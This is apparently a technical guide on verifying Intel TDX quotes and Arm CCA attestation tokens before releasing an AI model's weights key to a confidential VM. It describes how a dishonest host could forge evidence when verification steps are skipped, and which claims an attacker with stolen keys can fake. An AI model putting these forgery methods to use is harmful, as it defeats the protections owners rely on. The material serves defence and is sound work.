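| MRSIGNERSEAM | 48 | Signer of the module; all zeros for Intel's own | CPU |
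| SEAMATTRIBUTES | 8 | Module's configuration; zero in TDX 1.0 | CPU |
| TDATTRIBUTES | 8 | Debug flag and other settings | Hypervisor's choice, which the module reports |
| XFAM | 8 | Extended CPU features that the TD may use | Hypervisor's choice, which the module reports |
| MRTD | 48 | Measurement of the TD's initial memory | TDX module |
| MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | 48 each | Identifiers for the TD's configuration and owner | Whoever creates the TD |
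| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | 48 each | Runtime measurements | Software in the TD |
| REPORTDATA | 64 | Nonce, public key or hash | Software in the TD |

Owners can check the TDX module by requiring one exact MRSEAM, but they then need a new reference value for each release. They can instead accept any module with Intel's all-zero signer field and high enough version numbers. This second policy is easier to maintain and seems sufficient for most owners, since they already rely on Intel for the processor.

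MROWNER is an identifier that the TD's creator assigns. The hardware does not compute it, although the "MR" prefix suggests a measurement. A hosting company could put any customer's identifier there, so the field is useful only alongside measurements that the host cannot choose so freely.

The lowest bit of TDATTRIBUTES turns on debug mode, in which the hypervisor can read the TD's private memory and CPU state. Intel reserves the other seven bits of that byte for similar flags and advises verifiers not to trust a TD if any of the eight is set. Other bits affect security less directly. Intel's example is SEPT_VE_DISABLE, which changes what happens when the TD accesses a memory page it has not yet accepted. Intel recommends this flag for Linux.

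Version 5 of the format can carry two more fields for TDX 1.5, which bring the body to 648 bytes. One overview table in Intel's manual still gives 584, so software should read the length from the quote. TEE_TCB_SVN_2 holds the platform's current version numbers, while TEE_TCB_SVN holds those from the TD's launch. MRSERVICETD is the measurement of a migration TD, which lets the hosting company move a running TD to another machine. The migration TDs on the two machines check each other's evidence and exchange the keys that protect the memory being moved. An owner who ignores MRSERVICETD may therefore be trusting a migration TD they have never identified.

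### Eight checks

Anyone can verify a quote on any machine. Intel gives the host's operating system as one example of where to do this, but an owner who doesn't trust the host can't rely on a result produced there. Owners who have to verify a quote on a machine they don't fully control can use Intel's verification enclave, which returns its result with a MAC that only the owner's own enclave can check.

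Intel's verification library performs the first five of these checks and leaves the rest to whoever calls it:

1. Follow the certificates from the PCK to the verifier's own copy of Intel's root. If the verifier accepts whatever root comes with the quote, an attacker can invent the whole chain and sign any measurements without owning an Intel processor.
2. Look for the certificates on Intel's revocation lists. If a thief extracts a platform's key and Intel revokes the certificate, a verifier that skips the lists will go on accepting the thief's quotes.
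3. Check the identity of the quoting enclave, the PCK's signature on its report, and the hash of its signing key. Intel lets a platform's operator use a quoting enclave from another supplier. Without this check, a verifier might accept an enclave that signs reports without looking at the MAC.
4. Compare the platform's version numbers with Intel's current list. Skipping this lets through a genuine machine with a publicly known hole. Some of the numbers come from the body of the quote, so the result is provisional until the quote's own signature passes. Intel's library evaluates them last for this reason, or at least lists them last.
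5. Check the signature on the header and body with the quoting enclave's key. Otherwise the host could take a real quote and replace its MRTD. All the certificates would still pass, because none of them depends on the body.
6. Confirm that debug mode is off. MRTD covers memory pages and not this setting, so the approved image has the same MRTD in debug mode. A hypervisor could then read the weights key as soon as it arrived.
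7. Compare MRTD and the RTMRs with reference values, using the event log where necessary, and check the other security settings. Without this, the owner knows only that some TD is running on a genuine, patched machine, and the software in it could be the attacker's.
8. Find the expected nonce in REPORTDATA. Otherwise the host can replay an old quote. (Tying the quote to a particular connection takes more than a nonce.)

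*EAT profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) attestation result* (Kostal, Dittakavi and colleagues, 2024) defines how a verifier passes the quote's fields to a relying party in a signed token. Engineers at Microsoft and Intel wrote this Internet-Draft, which expired in June 2025. Its two sample tokens both give the platform's status as "UpToDate" with debugging disabled. But in both, all four RTMRs are zero, so no software ever extended them and the tokens contain no evidence about the kernel. SEPT_VE_DISABLE is also off in both. A key server that checked only for "UpToDate" and disabled debugging would release the key to a TD running any kernel. Intel's sample token is valid for five minutes and Microsoft's for eight hours.

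The library's checks depend on data from Intel, including the revocation lists and the current version numbers. Intel's terms require production systems to cache this data, and Intel currently sets it to expire 30 days after download. The library compares the expiry date with a time its caller supplies, so a verifier with a wrong clock can accept expired lists. A verifier without a trustworthy clock can instead compare the revocation list's serial number with the one it expects.

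### TCB recovery and "out of date" results

A platform's TCB level is the combination of patch versions of everything in its TCB, including the microcode, the loaders and the TDX module. Each component has a security version number, which increases only when an update fixes a security problem. When Intel learns of a flaw, it publishes a fix and usually raises the level that it expects of platforms. It calls the process of applying the fixes TCB recovery, and aims to carry one out twice a year. Recovery takes several steps:

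1. The hosting company installs the fixes, and reboots the machine if they are in the BIOS or in microcode that the BIOS loads.
2. If the fixes affect firmware other than the TDX module, the hosting company registers the platform with Intel again.
3. The hosting company fetches a new PCK certificate.
4. Verifiers fetch Intel's new list of versions.

The new certificate is necessary because the PCK depends on the TCB level. The Provisioning Certification Enclave derives the key from a secret in the processor and the level stated in the certificate. A platform can derive the key only for its own level or a lower one, so a valid signature shows that the platform is at least as well patched as its certificate states. But a patched machine that still uses its old certificate will look unpatched, so an "out of date" result sometimes means only that the hosting company has not yet replaced the certificate.

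Intel's library returns one of nine result codes. One means the check found no problems, and three are failures: an invalid signature, a revoked key or platform, and an unspecified error. The other five mean that the platform lacks a fix, needs a different configuration or needs protective changes in its software. The relying party has to decide which of these five to accept. The token format from Kostal and colleagues can list the Intel security advisories behind the result.

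Intel describes two ways to accept an out-of-date platform. The relying party can allow a grace period, so that hosting companies have time to install fixes. Or it can check whether the platform has the fix for a particular flaw, using the date that the library returns for the platform's TCB level. Suppose Intel announced the flaw on 10 March. If the level's date is 12 March, the platform has the fixes for that flaw and all those Intel announced earlier. If the date is the previous 14 November, the platform doesn't have the fix.

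A grace period is reasonable for data that loses its value quickly, but hard to justify for a key that the owner can never take back. Swidowski and colleagues found one vulnerability that let a hypervisor fully compromise a TD, and four others that leaked the TDX module's confidential memory. Intel fixed them in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14 of the module, depending on the platform, and Google found no sign that anyone had exploited them against its customers. Still, an owner who accepted an older module during a grace period would be relying on the hosting company not to use a published attack. Under a strict policy, however, the key server may block a working service from restarting until the hosting company updates the module.

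An "up to date" status also doesn't prove that a platform is free of vulnerabilities. A verifier that uses cached data may not learn of a new level for up to 30 days. Intel does not raise the level for every flaw; according to Swidowski and colleagues, Intel decides based on severity and other factors. The vulnerabilities they found were in the latest production release at the time, so fully patched machines had them too. New vulnerabilities continue to appear. For example, Intel's advisory on CVE-2026-20885 describes an authentication flaw in the TDX module that could expose information and let an attacker gain privileges. Intel rates its severity at 7.0 out of 10 and is releasing firmware updates.

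The level can also change while a TD is running. Intel (2025) describes a "TD-preserving" update, in which the old TDX module shuts down and a new one restores its state, and *x86/virt/tdx* (Gao, 2026) documents module updates for Linux. The newer quote format therefore has two sets of version numbers, one from launch and one current. If the launch numbers are old and the current ones are new, the TD ran for a time on a module with known flaws, and the host could have attacked it then. The safest response is to ask for a fresh TD, which is easy if the owner has not yet sent the key.

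### Formal verification of the TDX module

All of this depends on the TDX module's code. Google and Microsoft had each reviewed versions of the module before the 2025 review, whose reviewers still found new flaws. Version 1.5 also has 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0, largely to support moving TDs between machines and running VMs inside them. Formal verification tries to prove that a program behaves correctly for every possible input, which manual review and testing cannot do.

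In *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* (2026), Beyer, Chien and colleagues tried six existing verification tools on version 1.5.05 of the module. Four of the five researchers were at LMU Munich, and the fifth worked at Intel, which also helped to fund the project. They studied 22 of the module's 108 interface functions, which are the requests that a hypervisor or a TD can send it. They chose 16 hypervisor functions and 6 TD functions to represent different kinds of function and stages of operation. The work took ten to twelve person-months.

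Each function has a harness, a small program that calls it under controlled conditions. The harness gives the inputs and the module's internal state arbitrary values, then assumes, for example, that an address is invalid. After the call, it asserts that the function returned the right error code. The tool must either prove that assertion for every combination of values that fits the assumption or find a combination that violates it. Other tasks check whether a function leaves certain registers unchanged and whether it can reach each outcome in Intel's specification.

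This produced 418 tasks. At least one tool solved 245 of them, or 59%, within an hour of processor time per task. KLEE solved 237 and CBMC 117, while three of the six tools solved none, mostly because they couldn't handle the way firmware uses the C language. The results also depended heavily on how the harness filled data structures with arbitrary values. The tools solved 245 tasks when the harness used their built-in commands, 41 when it filled each structure byte by byte, and 2 when it filled them field by field.

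The researchers report no vulnerability in the module, but this is weak evidence that the module is safe. Their main findings concern the tools, and the 59% is a share of the chosen tasks, not of the code. Some tasks check only whether an outcome is possible, so solving one proves nothing about the function's safety. The tools also failed about 30% of the tests that check whether they can reach the start of the function, so in those cases they never examined the function.

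Coverage of attestation was thin. The tools solved 5 of 10 tasks for the function that creates a TD report, and 7 of 29 for the one that finalizes MRTD. The functions that add measurements to MRTD and the RTMRs were not among the 22. The harnesses also replaced the processor's special instructions with stand-ins that return arbitrary values, so the study does not test whether the CPU produces a correct MAC. (Sardar's models cover the attestation protocol itself.)

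Beyer and colleagues left several important properties for future work because the tools are not ready for them. They did not check whether information can leak from one TD to another, whether TDs running at the same time can interfere with each other, or whether the module can get stuck. They tested functions one at a time, so the results do not cover flaws that need a sequence of calls. Moving a TD to another machine, one of the main subjects of Google's review, takes a long sequence of calls.

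The module's version also matters, because Google found vulnerabilities in releases later than 1.5.05, and the fixes on that branch begin at 1.5.24. An owner who required the module the researchers studied would get one that Intel has since replaced for security reasons.

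## Checking an Arm CCA token

If the rented server has Arm processors, the confidential VM is a Realm and its evidence is a CCA token. The token has two parts, each produced by a different attesting environment. Hardware Enforced Security (HES) produces the part about the platform, and the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) produces the part about the Realm. A dishonest host could try to pair the platform part from a healthy server with a made-up Realm part, so the owner has to check the link between the parts as well as their contents. These checks are the same whether CCA is called layered or composite.

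### From power-on to the platform token

Arm's *AP - RSE Attestation Service* describes how this works in Arm's reference designs. There the RSE, a subsystem with its own firmware, does the work of the HES, and the RMM runs on the main processor. The machine starts in this order:

1. The RSE's bootloader loads the main processor's first boot stage, BL1, and stores its measurement. The main processor is not yet running.
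2. BL1 starts, authenticates and loads the next stage, BL2, and sends BL2's measurement to the RSE.
3. BL2 does the same for BL31, a monitor that keeps running at the processor's highest privilege level.
4. BL31 starts the RMM.
5. The RMM asks for its signing key, the Realm Attestation Key (RAK). The RSE derives the key and sends it through BL31.
6. The RMM asks for the platform token. The RSE collects the stored measurements and the chip's state, signs them, and returns the token through BL31.

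This chain of stages replaces the single "main bootloader" in Frost and colleagues' draft. It starts inside the RSE, so something measures every part of the bootloader except the very beginning. The list of software in the draft's sample token starts with RSE_BL1_2. Whatever runs before that is presumably in read-only memory, and the owner has to trust the chip maker about it.

According to *rss attestation flow*, a diagram of this boot sequence, the RAK comes from a seed installed at the factory and a hash of the firmware measurements. If the machine boots altered firmware, it gets a different RAK, and a platform token issued before the change will not match it.

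The RAK's private key passes through BL31 on its way to the RMM, so an attacker who controlled BL31 could copy it. Trusted Firmware-A's *RMM-EL3 Communication interface* describes an optional alternative in which the RMM has no access to the private key. The RMM sends each signing request to BL31, and either BL31 or the HES signs. TF-RMM, the open-source reference RMM, has supported this since version 0.6.0, according to its *Change-log and Release notes*. The RAK still signs the Realm token, so a verifier probably can't tell which method was used.

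Documents use different names for the platform token and the key that signs it. The draft by Frost and colleagues calls the key the CCA Platform Attestation Key (CPAK), while Arm's *Realm Management Monitor specification* (2024) calls it the Initial Attestation Key (IAK). The reference design's documentation calls the platform token the Initial Attestation Token.

### A request from a Realm

The RMM specification gives the steps by which a Realm gets a token:

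1. The key server sends a nonce to the Realm. The field is 64 bytes long, and the Realm pads a shorter nonce with zeros. Arm recommends at least 32 bytes of unique data.
2. Software in the Realm passes the nonce to the RMM, which returns the maximum size of the token.
3. The software calls the RMM repeatedly to collect the token in pieces. An interrupt can pause the work, in which case the software calls again.
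4. The Realm sends the finished token to the key server.

A Realm gets a finished token from the RMM, so the host does not have to run a signing service like TDX's quoting enclave.

### Delegated and direct mode

What the RMM does between steps 2 and 4 depends on the mode. Let *n* be the key server's nonce and H a hash function. In both modes, the RMM puts *n* into the Realm's claims:

Realm nonce = *n*

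The platform token has a nonce field too. In delegated mode, the RMM fills it with a hash of its own public key:

platform nonce = H(RAK public key)

The CPAK's signature therefore vouches for the RAK, and the RAK's signature vouches for the Realm.

In direct mode there is no RAK. The RMM hashes the whole set of Realm claims, including *n*, and the HES signs a platform token that contains the result:

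platform nonce = H(Realm claims)

The Realm's claims are sent with the platform token but are not signed. If the host changes even one byte of them, their hash no longer matches the nonce in the platform token, and the host cannot change that nonce without invalidating the CPAK's signature.

| | Delegated mode | Direct mode |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the platform's claims | CPAK | CPAK |
| Signature on the Realm's claims | RAK | None |
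| Platform nonce | Hash of the RAK's public key | Hash of the Realm's claims |
| Where the key server's nonce appears | Realm token only | Realm's claims, and through their hash in the platform token |
| When the HES has to sign | When the RMM requests a platform token for its key | For every request from a Realm |

Delegated mode probably scales better to many Realms because the HES does not have to sign for each request. Trusted Firmware-A's interface already lets BL31 signal the RMM to retry later, so that requests can queue for the HES.

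The owner is more likely to encounter delegated mode than direct mode. Delegated mode is the only mode in the token format of the 2024 RMM specification, and both the reference implementation and Islet, a separate implementation of the RMM, use it. Frost and colleagues describe direct mode, but their draft has only "TODO" in place of a sample token. They require direct mode to have a different profile, the label that identifies a token's format, so that a verifier can determine which of the two equations to check.

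### Why the platform token is not fresh

In delegated mode, nothing the key server sends reaches the platform token. The server's nonce shows that someone with the RAK signed the Realm's claims after the server chose the nonce. The CPAK's signature could be from the last boot, which may have been weeks ago.

The documents differ on when the RMM requests the platform token. In Frost and colleagues' section on binding, the RMM requests it during initialisation, but their diagram places the request in the run-time phase, and the accompanying text describes the RMM obtaining the token in response to a Realm. Arm's specification explains how a Realm requests the complete CCA token, but its attestation chapter does not specify when the RMM fetches the platform token. In Arm's account of the reference design, the RMM fetches the platform token early in its own start-up and later adds a Realm token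 whenever a Realm makes a request. Trusted Firmware-A's interface lets the RMM request the platform token during boot or afterwards, and a call with a new challenge may make the platform generate a new token.

The timing matters less than it seems, because the RMM would send the same hash of the RAK in either case. A platform token contains no proof of its age, even if the HES signed it a second ago. This fits Sardar's finding that only the Realm's evidence is fresh.

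A new signature would add little for most of the platform's claims, because the firmware measurements date from boot and the HES would sign the same hashes again. But some claims can change while the machine is running. The chip can enter a debug state, and TF-RMM 0.9.0 supports Live Firmware Activation, which replaces firmware without a reboot. If the RMM kept its boot-time token after such an update, the token would describe the old firmware. An owner who rents from a company that uses live updates should ask whether the RMM gets a new platform token after each one.

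### Claims about the platform

These are the main claims in the two tokens:

| Claim | Token | Contents | Comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation ID | Platform | 32 bytes that identify the platform's design | Manufacturer |
| Instance ID | Platform | 33 bytes that identify this platform's CPAK | Platform |
| Lifecycle | Platform | Whether the chip is in service, in debug or retired | HES |
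| Platform configuration | Platform | Hardware options, such as memory protection | Chip and device makers |
| Software components | Platform | Measurement and signer of each piece of firmware | Boot stages, through the HES |
| Personalisation value | Realm | 64 bytes of any kind | Whoever creates the Realm |
| Initial measurement | Realm | Hash of the Realm as built | RMM |
| Extensible measurements | Realm | Four running hashes | Software in the Realm, through the RMM |

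The Implementation ID is the same for every machine of one design. A verifier uses it to look up the design's reference values and certification status. The Instance ID distinguishes one machine from another, so an owner could use it to accept only the servers on a list.

The lifecycle claim is a two-byte number, which in the sample token is 12,291, or 3003 in hexadecimal. The first byte, 30, means "secured", the normal state of a machine in service. The implementer defines the meaning of the second byte, 03, so a verifier that accepted only 3000 would reject a healthy machine. A first byte of 40 means that someone is debugging the RMM's part of the system, 50 means recoverable debugging at the highest privilege level, and 60 means that the chip is out of service. Frost and colleagues suggest that a verifier could treat 40 and 50 as temporary problems, because the machine can return to the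 secured state. They also warn that any debug state exposes otherwise protected memory, so the owner should not release the weights key in either state.

The platform configuration includes the level of memory protection, which can be none, encryption, encryption with integrity, or encryption with integrity and replay protection. This could matter a great deal to an owner worried about physical attacks. But implementers choose the layout of the field, so the verifier needs their documentation to read it. A reference value can come with a mask that selects the bits to compare. If the expected value is CFCFCFCF and the mask is FF000000, the verifier compares only the first byte, and CF123456 passes.

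The sample token lists 13 software components, including the RMM, BL31 and four configuration files. The reported value for each component is not simply the hash of its code. The register starts at zero and the machine extends it, so the value is

H(0 ‖ H(component))

The hash of a firmware file does not match the value in the token, even on a good machine. After a live update, the value also includes the new firmware, and the verifier has to reconstruct that value from a log of updates.

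A verifier can instead accept any firmware from a known signer. Twelve of the sample's thirteen components share a signer and the other has a different one, so even this policy needs two entries. Unlike the security version numbers in a TDX quote, a CCA component's version is optional text whose meaning the vendor decides, so a signer-only policy would accept an old, correctly signed RMM with a known vulnerability. If the owner can't take back a key once it is released, a list of acceptable measurements is safer, though someone has to keep it up to date.

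Some optional claims need care. One contains the address of a verification service. The relying party reads this address before anyone has checked the token, so an attacker could have put it there. Frost and colleagues assume that the relying party already has its own list of trusted services, and uses the address only to choose from that list. Another claim is for machines with several roots of trust that could not agree on a single signer at boot. It identifies the others, because the machine might later run the Realm on their part of the hardware. (A separate claim covers devices that join the platform at run time.)

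### Claims about the Realm

The Realm Initial Measurement (RIM) has the same purpose as MRTD in TDX. The RMM computes a starting value from some of the Realm's settings. It then updates the measurement each time the host adds a page of data, creates a virtual processor that is ready to run, or changes the status of a range of protected memory. For each operation, the RMM writes a record that includes the current measurement, and hashes the record to get the next one:

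*M*ᵢ = H(recordᵢ), where recordᵢ contains *M*ᵢ₋₁

The RIM can't change once the Realm is active. It depends on the order of the operations that build the Realm, and Arm notes that the Realm's owner and the host must agree on that order beforehand. Two hosting companies could load the same image in different orders and get different RIMs, so the owner needs to know how the host's software builds a Realm before calculating the reference value. The Realm's settings determine the hash algorithm, which the token identifies.

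The four Realm Extensible Measurements (REMs) correspond to TDX's runtime registers. Software in the Realm extends them through the RMM, so a verifier should check the initial measurement first, as with TDX.

The personalisation value can distinguish Realms that run the same image. In the sample token, its 64 bytes spell out "The quick brown fox jumps over 13 lazy dogs" and then start the sentence again. The host supplies the value when it creates the Realm, and the RMM does not compute it, so a familiar value proves nothing on its own. The same is true of MROWNER in a TDX quote.

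The 2026 draft adds a claim whose value is either "shared" or "private", which apparently indicates whether the Realm shares its memory encryption context with other Realms. The value in the sample token is "private".

### Verification in order

A verifier can check a delegated token in eight steps:

1. Read the profile and check the encoding. The 2024 specification and the 2026 draft use different profiles, and even the number that marks the start of the token has changed, from 399 to 907. A verifier written for one may fail to read the other.
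2. Use the Implementation ID and Instance ID to find the CPAK's public key, and confirm that nobody has revoked it. The verifier has not authenticated these IDs yet, but a false one only leads to a key that fails the next step.
3. Check the CPAK's signature on the platform token.
4. Hash the RAK's public key, which is in the Realm token, and compare the result with the platform nonce.
5. Check the RAK's signature on the Realm token.
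6. Confirm that the lifecycle state is "secured".
7. Compare the firmware and the platform configuration with reference values.
8. Compare the Realm's nonce with the one the key server sent, and compare the RIM, the REMs and, if the owner uses it, the personalisation value with the owner's own values.

In direct mode, the verifier replaces steps 4 and 5 with a single check that the hash of the Realm's claims equals the platform nonce.

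Frost and colleagues describe the first six steps. They say that most deployments would compare the Implementation ID and the firmware's measurements and signers with reference values, and they leave the Realm's measurements to each deployment's policy. A key server that checked only the Implementation ID and the firmware claims would give the weights key to any software running in a Realm on approved firmware.

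The sample token shows how the binding works. Shortened to their first few digits, the relevant values are:

| Platform token | Realm token |
|---|---|
| Instance ID: 0107… | Nonce: 6E86… |
| Nonce: 0D22… | RAK public key: A401… |
| | Algorithm for hashing the RAK: SHA-256 |
| | RIM: 3113… |
| Signature by the CPAK: 31D0… | Signature by the RAK: 580B… |

The verifier uses the instance ID, 0107…, to look up a public key, then uses that key to check the platform token's signature, 31D0…. A valid signature confirms that the platform nonce is 0D22…. The verifier then hashes the whole encoded RAK, A401…, with SHA-256. If the result matches the full platform nonce, the HES has attested to this RAK, and the verifier can use it to check the Realm token's signature, 580B…. The verifier has no reason to believe that the RIM is 3113… until that check succeeds. If the key server sent 6E86… as its nonce,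 the Realm token is also fresh.

Suppose the host is running altered software outside any Realm. It generates a key pair, writes a Realm token with the approved RIM and the right nonce, and signs it. The signature is valid because the verifier checks it with the public key the host put in the token. A verifier that skipped step 4 would accept the token. Step 4 catches the forgery because the hash of the host's key, say 58E0…, doesn't match the platform nonce, which is still 0D22….

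To get round this, the host would need a platform token with the nonce 58E0…. The platform token therefore also identifies the part of the system that requested it. Frost and colleagues allow only the RMM's security domain as this value, so a verifier should reject a token with any other. The scheme depends on the HES recording the requester correctly, and on the RMM never requesting a token for somebody else's key.

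### Endorsements from many chip makers

One Intel root certificate covers every TDX machine. Other companies build the chips for Arm's architecture, so the keys and reference values for CCA have to come from the platform's manufacturer or someone it has authorised.

In the reference design, the CPAK has no certificate, so the verifier must get each machine's public key and two IDs from an endorser in advance. A verifier for 10,000 servers would need 10,000 keys, and a newly installed server would fail every check until the verifier received its key. Frost and colleagues also allow implementers to certify the CPAK. The verifier then follows a chain to a root certificate, much as it does for TDX, and may not need the IDs to find the key. Implementers who do so must use a different profile.

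Deshpande and Fossati (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements*, propose a common format for this material, based on CoRIM, a general format for reference values and endorsements. Reference values carry the Implementation ID, because every machine of one design can run the same firmware, while verification keys carry both IDs, because each key belongs to one machine. A single record has to describe all of a platform's measurements, which should stop a verifier from accepting a platform based on a partial list. The reference values in their example match the corresponding entries in the sample token, so suppliers would publish the extended hashes and the verifier could compare them directly.

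A platform's firmware may come from more than one company. Some CCA platforms check firmware signatures against keys installed during manufacture. Deshpande and Fossati provide separate lists of these keys for the chip's manufacturer and the device's manufacturer, each with up to eight sets of six keys. The owner may therefore be relying on both companies to keep their signing keys safe.

A common format makes endorsements easier to read, but the endorser may still not be independent. Some cloud companies design their own Arm server chips. If such a company also supplied the CPAK's public key and the reference values, the owner would be relying on the hosting company for evidence meant to protect against it. The company could register a key it had generated in software, and every signature would pass. An owner in this position should look for an endorsement or certification from somebody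 else.

### CCA's availability in late 2026

Public software records from 2026 suggest that CCA was still moving towards production use. On 5 February, Soby Mathew told the TF-RMM mailing list that a beta of the RMM 2.0 specification changed nearly all the calls between the host and the RMM. Mathew's team did not expect anyone to deploy the 1.x host interface in production, so it planned to move the main code to 2.0 and keep 1.x on a separate branch. The calls a Realm makes remain compatible, so customers should not have to rewrite the software inside their Realms.

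TF-RMM's release notes for version 0.9.0 describe an "initial alignment" with the 2.0 beta and list some capabilities as restricted or experimental. The Linux code that lets a host call the RMM was also unfinished in 2026, when developers were still discussing version 14 of a 44-patch series that includes *arm64: RMI: Add SMC definitions for calling the RMM*.

Developers can already try CCA without buying a chip, because TF-RMM runs on Arm's virtual platforms, which simulate the hardware. Islet has a command-line tool for inspecting a token and a demonstration with the open-source verifier Veraison. Simulator evidence is useful for testing a key server but does not protect any weights.

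This evidence about availability is indirect and does not rule out a commercial service, because a chip maker or cloud company can ship its own firmware and version of Linux without waiting for the public projects. But it does mean that the owner needs more than a provider's statement that its chips "support CCA". Before planning a deployment, the owner should ask for a token from a machine of the kind on offer, the endorsements needed to check it, and the name of the company that issued them.

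## What each kind of evidence still proves when a layer or a key is compromised

The checks on a TDX quote or a CCA token assume that the components that measure and sign are working as designed. If an attacker has taken over one of them or copied its key, only some of the claims in the quote or token remain reliable. The owner of the weights key can mostly work out which from the architecture. A formal analysis of TDX and CCA shows which components each guarantee depends on. Attacks published since 2025 show that an attacker can extract the most important of Intel's keys with equipment costing less than $1,000.

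### A formal analysis of TDX and CCA

The 2024 analysis by Sardar, Fossati, Frost and Xiong covers provisioning, in which the manufacturer installs secrets and certifies keys, as well as initialisation and the attestation protocol.

The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol. ProVerif gives the attacker control of the network and works out everything the attacker could learn or construct. Sardar, Musaev and Fetzer (2022), in *Inconsistencies in Specification of Intel TDX Remote Attestation*, list the rules it applies, which include these two:

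- knows(*key*) and knows(*message*) → knows(*message* signed with *key*)
- knows(*key*) and knows(*message* encrypted with *key*) → knows(*message*)

If no sequence of rules leads to a forbidden result, such as the attacker learning a signing key, the property holds in the model. If some sequence does, ProVerif tries to turn it into a complete attack. If ProVerif succeeds, the property is false; otherwise the result is inconclusive.

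The researchers tested four properties:

- **Integrity:** if the verifier accepts a set of claims, the attester really did report them.
- **Freshness:** the evidence answers the current challenge and is not a replay.
- **Secrecy:** the attacker never learns the attestation keys.
- **Authentication:** the verifier knows which attester it is dealing with.

Sardar, Niemi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Formal Verification of Attested TLS*, give the results side by side:

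| Evidence | Integrity | Freshness | Secrecy | Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDX, with the TCB Intel claimed | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| TDX, with the researchers' larger TCB | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| CCA platform | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| CCA Realm | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The two TDX rows differ only in which components are trusted. Intel's 2021 list left out the CPU and the TDX module, so the attacker may control them. The paper's abstract attributes the failures to initialisation, and they probably arise when the quoting enclave's key is certified. The quoting enclave proves its identity to the Provisioning Certification Enclave with a report that carries a MAC from the CPU. An attacker who controls the CPU can compute a valid MAC for a report about their own key, and the Provisioning Certification Enclave will certify that key. The attacker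 can then sign any claims in answer to any challenge, so integrity and freshness fail. Secrecy presumably fails because the CPU supplies the secrets that protect the other keys. A model of the attestation protocol alone can't reveal this problem because it starts with the quoting enclave's key already certified.

This was an error in Intel's list, not an attack on real machines, since no version of TDX could work with a dishonest CPU. Intel corrected the diagram in a 2023 white paper, published at the same web address as the old one. Sardar objected to this privately and publicly, and documented the change with archived copies.

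In CCA, the platform's evidence lacks freshness because the verifier's nonce reaches only the Realm token. An attacker can replay an old platform token, but only together with a Realm token signed by the Realm Attestation Key (RAK) identified in that platform token. The CCA model in the poster by Sardar and colleagues assumes a secure channel for the RAK and a verifier that already has the right public key for the platform.

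Authentication fails in every row. Sardar and colleagues call this "no server authentication" and give misconfiguration as an example. A valid quote shows that a genuine Trust Domain with these measurements answered the challenge, but not that it was the one the owner meant to reach. The evidence may identify the chip, but the protocol doesn't give the verifier an expected identity to compare it with. An attacker who can substitute a genuine Trust Domain running elsewhere with the same measurements therefore doesn't have to forge anything. Relay attacks on attested connections exploit a similar gap.

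The proofs are limited by the model they apply to. *formal spec TEE* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2024) bases its TDX part on an Intel architecture specification from June 2022, Intel's white paper, a certificate specification and discussions with the company, so it presumably doesn't cover features that Intel documented later. More importantly, ProVerif's rules treat encryption as perfect. No rule lets the attacker learn something by noticing that two ciphertexts are the same, but researchers later used such matches to extract keys that the model counts as secret.

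### What an attacker can forge

The table below takes one compromised element at a time and assumes everything else still works. "Derived" means the entry follows from the design. "Demonstrated" means researchers showed it on real hardware.

| Compromised element | What the attacker can forge | What remains reliable | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in the guest, after launch | REPORTDATA or the Realm's nonce; new entries in the runtime registers | Launch measurement; entries already recorded; claims about the platform | Derived |
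| TDX module, at run time | Every claim about any Trust Domain on the machine | The module's hash and version numbers, as a record of what the machine loaded | Derived |
| Quoting enclave's key | The whole body of the quote, including the module's hash | The platform's certificate, which identifies the chip and its patch level | Derived for TDX |
| Intel's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) | The whole body of the quote, signed with a key the attacker made | The same certificate | Demonstrated (TEE.fail) |
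| RAK | Every claim about any Realm on the machine | Platform token | Derived |
| RMM, at run time | Every claim about any Realm on the machine | Platform token, as a record of what the machine loaded | Derived |
| CCA Platform Attestation Key (CPAK) | Both tokens | Only the identity of the machine the key came from | Derived |

Taking over the TDX module or the RMM also gives the attacker access to the memory of the confidential VMs it manages, so a weights key that the owner has already released to one of them is at risk too. An attacker with a stolen signing key could forge evidence that leads the owner to send the next weights key to an unprotected machine, but the signing key alone doesn't give access to any VM's memory.

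A stolen RAK can stay useful for a long time. In Arm's reference design, rebooting a machine with the same firmware produces the same RAK. Patched firmware produces a new one, but the thief can keep using the old RAK with a recorded copy of the old platform token. The forgeries work until the verifier stops accepting the old firmware's measurements, which an owner may delay to avoid disrupting a service.

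A hijacked RMM can sign false claims with the real RAK. TF-RMM's option to keep the private key out of the RMM's reach helps somewhat, because the attacker can't extract the key and can request signatures only while controlling the RMM. This protection holds only if the HES does not issue platform tokens containing the hash of a key it did not generate. Otherwise, the attacker could get a token for a new key and use that key anywhere.

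### Why a launch measurement misses a later exploit

Suppose the confidential VM boots an approved image on 1 March. On 9 March, an attacker uses a malformed request to trigger a bug in the model server and run code inside the server program. On 10 March, the owner's key server sends a new nonce and gets a quote back.

That quote passes every check. Its signature is valid and its nonce is new. MRTD cannot change after launch, and the attacker's code does not need to extend the runtime registers, so the measurements still match. The quote correctly reports what the machine loaded on 1 March, and the same bytes loaded again would have the same bug. Measuring each new program before it runs would not help either, because the attacker's code runs inside a program that has already started.

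The TDX module has the same weakness. If a hypervisor exploited a bug in the running module, the module's hash, MRSEAM, would not change. Swidowski and colleagues found that a Trust Domain could be fully compromised, and a quote could still have shown an approved module during such an attack. The same reasoning applies to the RMM's entry in the CCA platform token.

The owner can narrow the gap by releasing the key soon after launch, before the VM has handled much outside input. Restarting VMs regularly also removes attack code that exists only in memory. But if the attacker copied the weights key on 9 March, they still have it after a restart on 11 March.

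### Attacks on the memory bus

An attacker may be able to steal a signing key from a working machine without exploiting a software bug. Memory encryption on current server processors is deterministic, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. Anyone who can record the traffic between the processor and its memory can therefore see when a value repeats. If the program chooses among a few possible values, the repeats can reveal which one it chose.

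The manufacturers accepted this weakness in return for memory capacity. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), Intel's earlier SGX for PCs varied the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel dropped such protections as it raised encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

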